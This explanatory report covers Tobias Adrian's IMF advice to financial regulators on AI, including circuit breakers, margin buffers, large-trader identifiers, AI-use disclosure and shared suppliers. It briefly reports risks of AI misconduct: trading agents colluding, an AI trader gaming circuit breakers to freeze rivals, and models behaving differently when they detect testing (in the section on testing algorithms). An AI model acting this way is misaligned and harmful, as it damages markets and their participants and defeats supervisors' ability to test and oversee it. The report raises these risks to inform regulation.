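# Tobias Adrian's recommendations for financial regulators facing AI

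## Who Tobias Adrian is and what he has asked regulators to do

Tobias Adrian is an economist who, from 2017 until 31 August 2026, was Financial Counsellor of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and director of its Monetary and Capital Markets Department. The IMF monitors the economies of its member countries and lends to those in difficulty. Adrian led its work on financial sector surveillance, monetary policy, digital finance and capital markets, according to Central Banking's *People moves*. He joined after a long career at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Fmi* (8 June 2026), which reported that Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had announced his departure. On 24 September the IMF (2026) announced that Georgieva intended to appoint Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank to the post from 4 January 2027. Adrian seems to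 have kept a tie to the IMF, since Jeffery (2026) called him an "IMF adviser" in *The IMF’s Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*, an interview published on 26 November. No other post had come to light by early December.

During his last two years in office, Adrian spoke and wrote repeatedly about what financial authorities should do as banks, funds and trading firms adopt AI. These authorities include regulators, which write the rules, and supervisors, which check that firms follow them. In many countries one body does both.

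### The four main texts

The first is a speech, *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Financial Markets and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2024), which Adrian gave in Shanghai on 6 September 2024. Japanese and US shares had fallen sharply a month earlier, on 5 August, and he used the episode as a warning. Hedge funds had reportedly made the fall worse when their algorithms spotted the same downward trend and acted together. He compared it with the "flash crash" in US shares in May 2010 and the sudden jump in US Treasury prices in October 2014. Since AI might make such moves faster and larger, he wanted authorities to review three safeguards: circuit breakers, which halt or slow trading when a price moves by more than a set amount; margin, the money and collateral that traders hand over against losses; and the strength of central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyer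 and seller and collect margin from both. He also worried that authorities might not know who nonbanks (financial firms other than banks, such as hedge funds, asset managers and proprietary trading firms) were, how they funded themselves or what they were doing.

Chapter 3 of the October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR), the IMF's twice-yearly report on risks to the world's financial system, came out a month later. It is by far the most detailed of the four texts. Eleven IMF staff members, not Adrian, wrote it, led by Nassira Abbas, Dirk Jan Grolleman and Benjamin Mosk and overseen by Charles Cohen and Jason Wu. Adrian headed the department responsible for the report and had told his Shanghai audience that the chapter was coming, so he presumably backed its broad lines, but specific proposals, such as a unique identifier for every large trader, are the staff's. The GFSR also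 does not commit the IMF's member governments. A disclaimer in the April issue of the *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes the views in it to staff and not necessarily to the Executive Directors, who represent those governments.

Both 2026 texts are Adrian's own and date from after the news that he was leaving. On 30 June he spoke at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. The first part of the speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026), covers the share prices and debts of AI companies, and the rest covers AI in lending, trading and risk management. He drew three lessons. Firms and supervisors must settle who is accountable for decisions that AI helps make. They must attend to speed, especially in markets that are hard to trade in. They must also narrow the gap in explainability, which is how well people can explain why a model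 produced a given output.

Then, on 23 July, the IMF published *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* under his name alone (Adrian, 2026). In it, he set three priorities for central banks and supervisors. The first is better oversight of AI in trading, in lending and in SupTech (the technology, including AI, that supervisors use in their own work). The second is a clearer view of who uses AI and whose systems they use. The third is closer international cooperation on operational resilience and cyber defence.

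In a fifth text, the June 2026 IMF Note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argued that the main danger of AI-assisted hacking is its scale, because so many institutions run on the same software and cloud services. This argument is relevant to shared suppliers but hardly at all to trading rules.

The table lists the main recommendations and where each appears. In "over-the-counter" markets, parties trade directly or through dealers, not on an exchange.

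| Task for the authorities | Shanghai, Sept. 2024 | GFSR chapter, Oct. 2024 | Sintra, June 2026 | IMF article, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review circuit breakers | Yes | Yes | As a question | No |
| Review margin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Track nonbanks and large traders | Yes | Yes | No | Within wider monitoring of AI-driven trading |
| Map shared AI suppliers | In outline | Yes | No | Yes |
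| Strengthen over-the-counter markets | No | Yes | Names the weakness only | No |
| Test for AI's behaviour under stress | No | Yes, of algorithms | No | Yes, in stress tests |
| Settle accountability and explainability | No | Discussed, not among the recommendations | Yes | In part |
| Build SupTech and supervisors' skills | SupTech | As good practice | No | Yes |
| Strengthen cyber defences | Fraud detection only | Yes | Names the threat only | Yes |

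### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In Shanghai, Adrian said that AI was still far from moving beyond supplying inputs to a trader's model to trading by itself. He noted that market participants were uncomfortable with the idea and wanted a human in charge for legal, ethical and risk-management reasons. By June 2026 he was discussing markets run by agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out a chain of decisions and actions with little human involvement. In Sintra, he warned that trading agents that respond to each other's moves "may promote collusion" and could raise systemic risk through their strategic interactions. Authorities would struggle to detect either problem because the strategies change quickly, are opaque and interact in ways that are hard to follow in real time.

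Adrian was describing a future in which trading is entirely agentic, and three weeks later he wrote that AI's impact so far "has been evolutionary rather than disruptive". IMF staff had already listed complex interactions between autonomous agents as a possible new risk in October 2024, and had cited theoretical work in which trading algorithms come to collude without anyone telling them to. Adrian's view of what regulators should prepare for had changed, though. The market participants whom the staff consulted in 2024 had expected humans to stay involved for another three to five years, until at least 2027.

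His treatment of market safeguards also shifted, though in a less obvious direction. In 2024 both he and the staff wanted circuit breakers and margin reviewed. The staff specified initial margin (collateral posted when a position is opened, to cover losses if the holder defaults) and variation margin (payments, daily or more often, that settle gains and losses on an open position). They also wanted a check on whether anti-procyclicality tools work. These tools are meant to reduce how much margin amplifies market swings, as happens when margin demands rise just as prices fall.

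In Sintra, Adrian no longer mentioned margin, and he discussed circuit breakers in a different context. He credited them with helping contain stress in the most heavily traded markets. But generative AI makes it quicker to write, test and launch a trading strategy, so fast automated trading could spread to private and over-the-counter markets, where such tools may work less well. He left open whether "our existing tools are well suited" to those conditions. In the July article, he mentioned neither circuit breakers nor margin. He asked for closer monitoring, better data and stress tests that capture how AI systems react to one another, to complement the capital and liquidity buffers that firms already hold.

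Adrian gave no sign that he had changed his mind about circuit breakers and margin. The July article may omit them because it is for central banks and supervisors, whereas the staff had also addressed their advice on circuit breakers to trading venues and their advice on margin to central counterparties. Still, a regulator who read only the 2026 texts would miss the two most concrete measures the IMF had proposed for fast markets.

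### The evidence behind the 2024 chapter

Data on how financial firms use AI were scarce in 2024, so IMF staff met with banks and dealers, asset managers, AI vendors, academics, rating agencies and firms that run market infrastructure. They received detailed responses from 27 stakeholders who worked directly with AI. The staff asked where firms used AI in investing, how autonomous they expected trading to become, what risks they saw and what guidance they expected from regulators. They tabulated the answers to questions they could ask everyone consistently. They also consulted 10 supervisors of capital markets in advanced and emerging economies.

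Twenty-seven informed people can describe in detail how a technology works inside firms and what its users fear. Their main concerns included herding, in which many models make the same trade at once, and reliance on a few vendors. Their answers cannot show how common any practice is, because a single respondent shifts a percentage by nearly four points and people whose business is AI are not a cross-section of finance. Some answers also concerned their own interests. The participants agreed that supervisors should offer guidelines and best practices rather than strict rules, which is a reasonable view of a fast-changing technology but also what one would expect from firms facing the rules.

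The definitions were also unclear. The staff separated established "AI/ML models" from "sophisticated AI models", but put neural networks in the first group and deep learning, which uses large neural networks, in the second. A respondent who reported using AI might have meant a technique the firm had used for two decades.

The staff also reviewed what authorities had done in the 24 jurisdictions whose stock exchange operators had listed companies worth more than $1 trillion in total as of March 2024. The review covered 26 financial market authorities, three of them in the United States. Governments had begun to write AI strategies and to act on data protection and cybercrime. Financial supervisors had mostly held consultations and clarified how existing rules apply to AI, and had taken little enforcement action.

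This is decent evidence that authorities in large markets were cautious in 2024, but it is weaker evidence about the world as a whole. The threshold excluded small markets, and 11 of the 26 authorities are in the European Economic Area, where much financial law is shared, so their similar behaviour counts for less than 11 independent choices would. Counting initiatives also doesn't show whether any of them worked.

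### What the IMF, FSB and IOSCO can require

Nothing in the four texts binds a regulator. The IMF can examine and advise, and in July 2026 Adrian named the channels it uses: surveillance, assessments of countries' financial sectors, and "capacity development", which mostly means training and technical help. Countries with systemically important financial sectors must undergo the assessment but need not follow its recommendations. The IMF does attach conditions to its loans, but countries with very large stock and derivatives markets seldom borrow from it, so those conditions rarely affect the markets Adrian had in mind.

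Two other bodies work on the same questions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities, mainly those of the G20 countries. International Finance's *Andrew Bailey-led Financial Stability Board publishes its 2025 annual report* describes its job as monitoring the global financial system and making recommendations. The FSB cannot make law. Its members commit to carrying out what they have agreed and review one another's progress, which creates pressure but no legal duty. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) sets standards for securities regulators, which oversee exchanges, brokers and funds. An IOSCO standard becomes binding only when a national regulator or legislature puts it into its own rules.

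The power to compel firms therefore lies with national authorities, and in the European Union partly with EU authorities. A securities regulator can make an exchange change its circuit breakers. A bank supervisor can demand a list of the AI suppliers a bank depends on, but may not be able to demand one from a hedge fund. IMF staff noted in 2024 that banks also face stricter requirements to explain their models than nonbanks do, which gives nonbanks an advantage in using complex models and makes the financial system as a whole less transparent.

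### The IMF's position since August 2026

The first GFSR after Adrian's departure appeared in October 2026. According to the IMF's *Coming Soon* (2026) notice, its two analytical chapters covered hedge funds and tokenization, the representation of financial assets as digital tokens. Neither was about AI in trading. Vamvakidis and Jason Wu, who had helped oversee the 2024 chapter, summarised the report in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (2026). They treated AI mainly as an investment boom that could end badly. They described 14 circular deals since 2023, in which AI firms received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Their priorities were sustainable public debt, limits on leverage in AI, private credit and other nonbank sectors, and stronger cyber defences.

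That continues the first half of the Sintra speech more than the second. Adrian had said in June that the boom did not so far look like a classic bubble, but he had also warned that large technology firms were taking on long-term debt to buy chips and data centres that might soon be obsolete.

On 3 December, at a conference the IMF held jointly with China's central bank, Georgieva included herding by AI trading agents among the growing vulnerabilities, 杜 (2026) reported in *全球央行迎宏观调控新课题，潘功胜、IMF总裁共议AI挑战* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. She called for urgent spending on cyber defence, close monitoring of financial exposures, and fuller and more timely supervisory data, a request close to Adrian's in July. She also said policymakers must ask whether existing capital requirements and concentration limits for banks are strong and broad enough for change of this speed and scale, now that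 nonbanks matter more.

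## Resetting circuit breakers and margin rules for faster markets

Adrian's case for reviewing circuit breakers and margin depends on the prediction that AI will make prices move faster, and perhaps further, than the people who set today's limits expected. IMF staff gathered the evidence for this in October 2024, and researchers have added better evidence since. Together, this is enough to justify a review, but not to determine what the new limits should be.

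### Does AI make markets faster?

The IMF staff first looked at exchange-traded funds (ETFs), funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. ETFs that use AI to choose and rebalance their holdings replaced far more of their portfolios each year than other ETFs did. But all the AI-driven ETFs together held less than $1 billion, under 0.003% of the value of US shares, so they could have doubled their trading without noticeably affecting the market. The staff also cited a contrasting study, Chen and Ren (2022), which found that AI-powered mutual funds traded less than funds run by people and performed better partly for that reason.

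The staff then showed that turnover at three AI-driven ETFs rose in the turmoil of March 2020. But almost everyone traded more that month, and without figures for ordinary funds over the same weeks, the increase does not show that AI made a difference.

The third piece of evidence is the stock market's reaction to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings, which are long documents that a language model can read in seconds. The staff measured how much of the S&P 500's move in the 15 minutes after each release happened in the first 45 seconds. They kept only releases that moved the index by more than 0.2%, which left 15 from before language models and 15 from after. In the later group, the first reaction was a better guide to the index's move over the full 15 minutes.

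The 2017 publication of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a poor dividing line because ChatGPT came out more than five years later. Many of the "after" releases date from a time when few traders could have used such a model. Faster data feeds or the return of high inflation could explain the change equally well. Even a solid result would reveal little about crashes, because a first reaction that proves right is a sign of a market working well.

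The staff's evidence on order cancellations is about algorithmic trading in general. High-frequency traders constantly post and cancel orders, but cancellations per executed trade fall sharply as expected volatility rises. Hidden orders, which large investors use to avoid moving the price, become more common. The staff read this as a sign that fast traders withdraw under stress, which is plausible because firms often program their algorithms to cut risk or shut down when prices behave strangely. In a Dutch survey of energy traders that the staff cited, 14 of 15 had position limits on their algorithms and 13 had price limits. But the ratio would also fall if cancellations held steady and the number of trades jumped, as it does in a sell-off. The staff also found that sudden jumps in individual share prices had become rarer since 2007, a period in which algorithms took over much of the market.

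Better evidence comes from ChatGPT's outages, which cut off investors' access at times unrelated to the market. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume in US shares dropped during outages, especially for companies with fresh news. SMU, the Singapore university that published the results, put the drop at roughly 10% of average volume. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, estimates a 5.6% fall for retail investors. Cheng and colleagues also found that short-run price swings shrank during outages, which suggests that ChatGPT users were adding to them, probably by trading on real information. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that prices absorb news more slowly during outages. In its model, wider adoption helps at first and then hurts, because users start to make the same mistakes at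 the same time.

Two further studies are consistent with this but offer weaker evidence. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023, revised October 2025) found that the profits from trading on a language model's reading of headlines shrank as more investors adopted such models. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, had models read company news published before the US market opened. Between January and July 2026, the commercial models' readings were weakly correlated with each share's overnight move and not at all with its move after the open, so anyone who waited for the open to trade on them was too late. But the study can't show that AI caused this speed, because it has no earlier period for comparison and prices were already reacting to company news within minutes in the 1980s.

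Investors' use of AI does affect prices. But nobody has shown that it has caused or deepened a crash, and most of this evidence concerns people consulting a chatbot rather than machines trading alone. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the Sintra forum where Adrian also spoke, Bank of England official Breeden (2026) said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November 2026 traders were still calling agentic trading "a long way off", according to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, though they have an interest in protecting their jobs. The case for resetting the safeguards is therefore precautionary, and a regulator should weigh the drawbacks of each change with that in mind.

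### What the safeguards did in 2010, 2014 and 2024

The three episodes Adrian cites as precedents went wrong in different ways, and none has been shown to involve AI in today's sense of the term.

On 6 May 2010, US shares fell and largely recovered within about half an hour. The S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its low. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered because the Dow Jones index fell by less than the required 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that rule applied only until 2:30 p.m. and the plunge came at about 2:45. The Chicago futures exchange did help by automatically pausing its main S&P 500 contract for five seconds, after which the contract's price began to recover. Individual shares had no such protection on most venues, and some traded for a cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders went to other exchanges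 that had not slowed theirs. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

On 15 October 2014 the yield on the ten-year US Treasury note fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. Dealers and trading firms trade Treasuries on several electronic platforms and directly with one another. No rule halted trading across the whole market, and the move reversed without a halt. Because bond prices rise when yields fall, a circuit breaker triggered only by falling prices would have missed the initial spike. IMF staff cited a 2017 study by Adrian, Fleming and Vogt, which found that liquidity in the Treasury market depends on how large a presence high-frequency traders have there.

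The fall of 5 August 2024 was slower and much larger. Japan's Nikkei 225 lost 12.4% in a day and regained most of it the next. Circuit breakers in Osaka paused trading in share-index futures, as designed, but selling resumed afterwards. In the United States, the S&P 500 lost 3%, less than half the fall needed to trigger a halt. Many investors had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy other assets, and had to sell as volatility and margin demands rose. A halt would have given them more time but not the cash to meet those demands, so the episode is a stronger argument for reviewing margin rules than for reviewing circuit breakers.

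Adrian said in Shanghai that new circuit breakers and disclosure rules had improved markets after past flash events. He is right about US shares, for which regulators introduced trading pauses for single shares within weeks of the 2010 flash crash and later lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts.

### Designing a circuit breaker

US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the decline reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading ends for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. The 7% rule would have halted trading in May 2010, but only shortly before prices began to recover.

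A regulator who wants to reset such a rule has several choices to make, and they interact.

- **Threshold.** A low one catches trouble early but stops trading on days when bad news justifies a large fall.
- **Reference price.** The previous close is simple and everyone knows it. The US rule for single shares instead uses the average price over the past five minutes, with a band of 5% either side for most large companies. That catches a sudden drop and misses a steady one: a share losing 1% a minute stays only about 3% below its own recent average, and could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause.
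- **Length.** Five seconds was enough in 2010 for algorithms to come back. People who must decide whether to commit money, or find cash for a margin call, need much longer.
- **Scope.** Halting one share contains a faulty order or a false rumour. Halting everything suits a general panic, but it also stops people from selling what they need to sell.
- **Coordination.** If one venue halts and another doesn't, trading moves to the second, where there may be fewer buyers. Futures and the shares behind them need matching rules for the same reason.

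If AI compresses an afternoon's fall into two minutes, a circuit breaker based on the previous close still triggers at the same price. But short, automatic pauses in single shares and futures become more important, as does how quickly trading venues notify each other of them. There is a case for changing the 7% threshold only if AI makes price moves larger or more often wrong. The IMF staff wrote that breakers "may need to be re-parameterized" and left the parameters to the authorities.

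Critics have long objected that a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is meant to stop. As prices near the threshold, traders rush to sell because they fear being locked in. Economists call this the magnet effect, and China is the usual example. From the first trading day of 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January the index hit the first limit, then reached the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the entire session, including the halt, lasted less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

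On an index of 10,000, China's triggers would be 9,500 and 9,300. After the first halt, a further fall of only 200 points, or about 2%, would close the market. In the United States, the gap between the first two triggers is 600 points. China's narrower gap probably caused much of the damage, although Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week, including a weakening currency.

The theory behind the objection is sound. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modelled investors who have borrowed to buy shares and can't adjust their positions during a halt. They sell in advance, so prices fall, volatility rises and the halt becomes more likely. Circuit breakers have worked better in practice than the theory suggests. The US market hit its 7% threshold on four days in March 2020 but never went on to reach 13%, even though most of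 the session remained when trading resumed on three of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market, though the exchanges were judging their own mechanism. The IMF staff's warning that poorly designed breakers can worsen volatility is best read as advice about spacing and calibration, not as a reason to abandon them.

AI could strengthen the objection. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, accepted that breakers have helped contain flash crashes because they give people time to work out what is happening. But an AI trader could learn to exploit the rule. It might push a falling price past the threshold to stop rivals from trading, or take positions ahead of the auction that restarts trading. Brunnermeier was even more sceptical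 of kill switches, which cut off an algorithm's orders immediately. Algorithms supply most of the liquidity in many markets, so switching them off would leave hedges half finished and set off margin calls. He proposed separate venues for fast AI trading and for slow, simple orders, so that people would still have somewhere to trade if the fast venue failed.

He called this speculative, and it would have a drawback every day, since splitting a market leaves fewer buyers and sellers in each part. Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier*, doubted that AI would make markets fundamentally different, given how complicated they already are, and noted that differences between AI systems make coordination harder. For now, Brunnermeier's paper gives regulators good reason to test whether halts can be gamed, but only weak support for breaking up markets.

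### Testing algorithms before they trade

The IMF staff suggested testing algorithms in controlled environments to see how they behave in extreme conditions. For a single algorithm, this means running it through past and invented crashes and checking that its limits work. The harder problem is that algorithms that are safe individually can be dangerous together. If fifty firms each program their algorithm to stop trading when volatility doubles, each algorithm passes its own test, but the market loses fifty traders at once.

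So the test has to include other traders. *Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, puts agents based on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The BIS plans to compare them with simple rule-following agents, find out what makes them act alike, and see whether they amplify stress. Breeden said such work could also explore whether markets need a new guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker, in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The project was still under way in June 2026. Its results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use, which firms have little reason to reveal. Some AI models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, a concern both Breeden and Brunnermeier raised.

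### Margin: the same money, sooner or later

Take a trader with a $100 million futures position. In calm times the central counterparty asks for initial margin of 5%, or $5 million. Prices then move 4% against the trader, who owes $4 million in variation margin. Because the market now looks riskier, the central counterparty also raises initial margin to 10%, which means another $5 million. The trader must find $9 million at once. (The example ignores the small change in the position's value.)

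A margin buffer spreads the burden of higher requirements over time. For example, a central counterparty could collect 25% more initial margin than it needs in calm times, then let traders use the extra when requirements rise.

| | No buffer | 25% buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial margin held in calm times | $5 million | $6.25 million |
| Variation margin due after the 4% loss | $4 million | $4 million |
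| Extra initial margin due | $5 million | $3.75 million |
| **Total due at once** | **$9 million** | **$7.75 million** |
| Total paid in by the end | $14 million | $14 million |

The trader pays the same $14 million with or without the buffer. The buffer moves $1.25 million of it from the worst day to the calm period before, but that money sits idle in the meantime. The buffer doesn't reduce the $4 million, which is a real loss, matched by a gain for the trader on the other side. EU rules have long included a buffer of at least 25% among the tools that central counterparties can choose from to dampen swings in margin.

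This example illustrates all four pieces of further work that the IMF staff wanted. Traders should be ready for the $4 million call. Regulators should understand how quickly margin models raise the requirement from 5% to 10%. They should also ask whether 5% was too low and whether tools such as the buffer work. Central counterparties should pass variation margin on promptly. Prompt payment matters because the trader who gained $4 million also faces the $5 million increase in initial margin. That trader needs to find only $1 million if the gain arrives the same day, but needs the full $5 million that night if it arrives the next morning.

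The effect of AI on margin again depends on whether price moves get larger or only faster. Central counterparties set initial margin to cover the time it takes to close out a defaulter's position, usually a day or more. If a day's fall happens in ten minutes, that amount stays the same, but firms have less time to raise the cash. A central counterparty can respond by calling for margin several times a day, which protects it against a default but takes cash from traders during a crash that may reverse within the hour, as in 2010. Keeping initial margin higher at all times would avoid this, but it makes hedging more expensive and may push trades into markets where nobody collects margin.

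### Why over-the-counter markets escape these tools

The weakness Adrian pointed to in private and over-the-counter markets comes mostly from how they trade. A circuit breaker needs a price that everyone can see and a venue that can stop trading. A corporate bond may not trade for days, and when it does, the price is whatever two parties agree on. A regulator could halt one electronic platform, but dealers would keep trading by phone or message. In a crisis, these markets tend to stop anyway because dealers quote terrible prices or don't answer. Margin requirements are also uneven because many trades never go through a central counterparty.

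The IMF staff proposed that authorities collect and publish more detail on trades, make firms plan for a loss of liquidity, reward dealers who keep quoting prices, encourage central clearing, and require margin on derivatives that are not centrally cleared. If these measures failed, central banks could lend to banks that make markets, or help nonbank dealers indirectly by easing funding conditions.

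Little of this advice is specific to AI, and some of it is already law. The main financial centres phased in margin rules for uncleared derivatives between 2016 and 2022, so the advice matters most for countries that have not. Those rules don't help with corporate bonds, which aren't derivatives. The staff noted that AI does best in markets with plenty of real-time data, so publishing better data on bond trades would help regulators but also attract the fast automated trading they are worried about. That may still be worthwhile, since such trading usually improves liquidity in normal times, but firms should have plans for a sudden loss of liquidity in place before this trading increases.

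Central bank lending is the remedy most likely to work in a crash, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because firms that expect a rescue take more risk. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability*, a commentary from November 2024, went further than the IMF staff, arguing that in faster markets such lending must be widely available and "truly automatic". If a committee had to meet to approve the lending, it would come too late in a ten-minute crash. But most flash crashes have ended before any central bank could act, and automatic lending would commit public money in many episodes that would have passed without it.

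### What IOSCO, the Basel Committee and the FSB have already asked for

Documents that barely concern AI contain much of the detail missing from Adrian's advice. IOSCO's 2018 report on extreme volatility recommended that trading venues have mechanisms such as halts and price limits, calibrate and monitor them, tell regulators how they work, and communicate with other venues when one triggers. The report covered algorithmic trading but came out before language models had any role in markets. It gives regulators most of what they need to review circuit breakers for AI, but it does not address whether an adaptive trader could exploit them.

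On margin, the IMF staff took their list from a 2022 review prompted by the enormous margin calls of March 2020. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, wrote the review with IOSCO and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), which sets standards for clearing and payment systems. In their final reports in January 2025, the three bodies asked central counterparties, among other things, to give traders tools for estimating how much their margin could rise. In December 2024, the FSB recommended that nonbanks that face margin calls, such as funds and insurers, include those calls in their stress tests and keep enough cash and usable collateral to meet them.

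None of the margin work is about AI. The FSB and IOSCO have treated AI separately, and the FSB's consultation of June 2026 concerned how firms should adopt it responsibly. The separation does little harm for margin, because a firm that can meet a $9 million margin call can do so whatever caused the price to move. It does leave a gap in timing, because a fund that plans to sell bonds tomorrow to pay a margin call made today may pass a conventional stress test and fail in a market where several calls arrive in one afternoon. In July 2026, Adrian recommended stress tests that capture the speed of AI-based decisions. This would have its most practical effect on margin, where supervisors could take the FSB's recommendations as they stand and shorten the time that the tests allow firms to pay.

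## Collecting data on nonbanks, AI use and shared suppliers

To test whether funds could survive an afternoon of margin calls, supervisors must know which funds hold large positions and how they decide to sell. Supervisors usually have this information about banks or can demand it, but Adrian complained in Shanghai that they may not have it about nonbanks. IMF staff expected AI to make the problem worse. Nonbanks already hold over half of the world's financial assets, and they may attract more trading because they face lighter rules on explaining models. AI models could also build portfolios that span many assets, countries and trading venues, while most regulators watch one market or one country.

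The "over half" figure for nonbanks includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, which report a good deal to their regulators, so it overstates how much regulators can't see. Hedge funds, proprietary trading firms and family offices (private firms that invest a family's wealth) are harder to see. One family office, Archegos Capital Management, built up huge positions in a few shares through swaps with several banks, each of which saw only its own contracts. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, the banks together lost more than $10 billion. AI played no part, but the case shows what a regulator can miss when nobody adds up one trader's positions across banks.

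The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, found that vulnerabilities are more pronounced in some parts of the nonbank sector. Protections against system-wide risk are also less developed there, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

### Identifying large traders

The IMF staff proposed that every large trader have a unique identifier and give its broker information about its activities, which authorities could then monitor. The United States already has such a system for shares and listed options. A 2011 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule defines a large trader as anyone whose trades reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. The trader must add up its trades across all its accounts and brokers, register with the SEC, and give its identifier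 to each broker. Brokers keep the identifier with their trading records and give those records to the SEC on request.

Suppose a fund buys $18 million of shares through each of two brokers on the same day. Each broker sees a client below the $20 million threshold, but the fund has traded $36 million in total, so it must register. The SEC can then use a shared number to combine the fund's trades from both brokers. Without that number, investigators would have to match names and accounts across many brokers while trying to work out what caused a crash.

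The rule has gaps that a country copying it should consider. It doesn't cover swaps, so it would not have revealed the positions Archegos built. The threshold needs to suit the market, because $20 million is a small sum in US shares but could be most of a day's trading on a small exchange. A national number also stops being useful once a trader moves to another country's market. The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that the G20 backed after the 2008 crisis, could link records across borders if regulators also know who owns each entity.

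Even a complete set of identifiers shows only who traded, not whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI model made the decision. Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to include a code in their transaction reports for the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision, but a two-line rule and a neural network get the same kind of code. Most fund managers don't have to file these reports, so a hedge fund's trade can appear under the fund's name with no mention of the algorithm that made it. Regulators therefore have to ask firms about the models they use.

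### Disclosing the use of AI

In 2024 the IMF staff wanted nonbanks to disclose "AI-relevant information". In *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, a reprint of the July 2026 article, Adrian asked for more transparency about how firms use "key models". Neither text includes a template, so regulators must decide what counts as AI, what to ask, how often to ask it and who receives the information.

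Public disclosure would help investors and researchers, but firms could use it as marketing. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Rivals who knew which model a large fund relied on might also be able to predict its trades. Reporting confidentially to the regulator avoids both problems, and large US hedge fund managers already file confidential reports on their borrowing and positions.

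How regulators define AI use affects how useful the data is. The Dutch markets regulator, cited by IMF staff, found that trading firms reported using machine learning, explicitly or implicitly, in 80% to 100% of their algorithms. If a regulator asked these firms only whether they used AI, it would learn little because nearly all would say yes.

Adoption surveys have the same weakness. About one in five EU enterprises used some form of AI in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than the year before, according to figures in Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), a study for the ECB. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Neither figure measures how many firms let a model place trades. The ECB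 study warned that surveys are not directly comparable because their definitions, populations and questions differ, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

Asking firms what an AI system does is more useful. Since 2019, India's securities regulator has required brokers and other intermediaries to report each quarter whether an AI system initiates or executes orders, who built it, and what safeguards it has against abnormal behaviour. To assess the risks Adrian describes, a regulator would also want to know the underlying model's name and version, the system's main data suppliers and cloud provider, the value of the positions it influences, and whether a person must approve its trades.

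This last question is worth repeating regularly. According to the Brussels Times, ECB president Christine Lagarde said most uses of AI in finance still involved limited autonomy, but agents were gaining discretion in areas such as trading strategies. Yet the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that fewer than half of the member authorities that replied to a survey in early 2025 collected AI data every year, and none did so more often. A sensible compromise is a short annual form, with prompt notice when a firm changes the model behind a large trading strategy or lets that model act without approval.

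Firms can reasonably object that reporting costs money, and for a small fund the cost may exceed any benefit to the financial system. A regulator can exempt small funds and add a few questions to existing forms for the rest. One authority told the Financial Stability Board that its voluntary survey had a very high response rate because the questions were simple.

The second objection is that disclosure endangers trade secrets. The form can leave out trading signals and code. Regulators also have good reason to collect little data, because confidentiality is never complete. Hackers broke into the SEC's filing system in 2016 and traded on what they found.

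The third objection, that labels mean little, is the strongest. When firms modify a model they bought, some call it "third-party" and others call it "internally developed". Asking for the model's name largely solves this problem, but regulators still need to talk to a firm to judge how much it depends on the model.

### Mapping shared suppliers

The same form would provide much of the data for Adrian's third task, finding out where many firms depend on the same data, models or cloud services. Knot (2024), then chair of the FSB, said in his speech *The AI adventure* that the many AI applications on offer all seemed to rest on "perhaps just three or four" models. The best survey evidence comes from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that outside suppliers implemented 33% of UK financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The FSB reported that the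 three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of model suppliers, up from 18%. That share doesn't measure spending or reliance, and firms rated only about 16% of the outside implementations as highly material.

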